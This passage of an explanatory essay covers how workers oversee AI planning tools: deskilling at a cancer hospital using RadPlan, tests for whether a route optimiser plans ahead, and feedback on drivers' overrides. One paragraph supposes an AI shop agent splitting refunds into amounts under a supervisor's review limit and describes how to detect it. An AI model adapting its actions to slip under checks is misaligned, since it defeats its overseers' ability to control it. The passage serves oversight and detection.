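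Still, the plans that people stopped making had also given them something to compare the AI's plan with. A dosimetrist who has made three plans by hand can see whether the AI's plan is better, and whether an odd choice in one part of it allows a gain elsewhere. Without those plans, people mainly judge the AI's plan by whether it looks right, and what looks right can change as they see more of its plans. A physicist said the program's suggestions "all start to look 'right' to me, even when they're not perfect".

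The Bayes calculation shows how this could mislead someone. It assumed that 80% of a system's wrong steps looked odd to the worker. Suppose the worker's judgment weakens until only 40% do, while the share of right steps that look odd stays the same. With the short-sighted system, the number of odd-looking steps in every 1,000 falls from 125 to 85. The system seems to have improved by about a third, although it makes as many mistakes as before, so the worker sees even less reason to practise.

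Growing trust, like that of the logistics experts who used a planning system for several years, therefore doesn't show that anyone has tested the belief behind it. At the hospital, however, attention declined unevenly. Specialists paid more attention to rare or complex cases, and one senior doctor ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. The researchers were more concerned about newer staff, who might never develop the skills that let experienced colleagues recognise a bad plan.

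### Feedback that would reveal foresight

A worker can test whether a program plans ahead, without waiting to see how its plan turns out, by changing a later part of the job and checking whether the first step changes. In the first delivery example, with parcels for addresses 3 km east, 4 km west and 12 km east of the depot, a route optimiser sends the driver west first. If someone removes the furthest parcel and reruns the program, it sends the driver east first, because that route is now 10 km and starting west would make it 11 km. A short-sighted program would start in the east both times.

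If the first stop changes, something about the last parcel affected it, though the driver should try this with a few lists in case the program makes some choices at random. If the first stop stays the same, the test proves little, because that stop may be best with or without the last parcel. The Allegheny screeners ran a similar test when they left one relative out and compared the scores.

A similar test could show whether an AI agent anticipates its overseer. The shop supervisor could announce that the review limit is dropping from £200 to £100, then look at refunds of every size. If refunds of £150 become rare and pairs of £75 become common, the agent is probably adapting to the check. The supervisor could also get feedback that describes the adaptation directly. In one version of a negotiation game in *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills*, players learned after every bid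 whether the computer had classed their play as cooperative or aggressive, because people may find it hard to notice that an opponent has beliefs about them.

To judge whether a program's plans are good, and not just that it plans ahead, drivers who override a route need an estimate of what that route would have achieved, given that day's traffic and road closures. In the van example, the handheld device could report that driving past the house would have got the parcel to the business at minute 6 instead of minute 11. On the day the road was closed, it should report that stopping at the house saved five minutes, because drivers would have little reason to believe a device that reported only their mistakes.

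Two practices at the cancer hospital provided part of this. One specialist made at least one plan a week without the AI, which maintains the specialist's planning skill and provides a comparison for the AI's plan. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and whoever guessed closest won a coffee. The bet could show colleagues that they were wrong about what the program does, but not whether its plan was any good. Both practices were personal initiatives rather than hospital policy.

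The hospital also worked with the researchers to add a display showing who had changed earlier plans, when and why. Specialists said seeing colleagues override the AI helped them judge when not to rely on it. At meetings, some also raised cases where they disagreed with the AI. These practices spread knowledge that the program lacked, but a colleague's reason for rejecting a plan doesn't show how that plan would have turned out.

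None of these workplaces is known to have routinely shown workers what their overrides gained or lost. UPS came closest with its routing game, but the game was for managers. Drivers got demonstration rides, but these came before they had to start following ORION.
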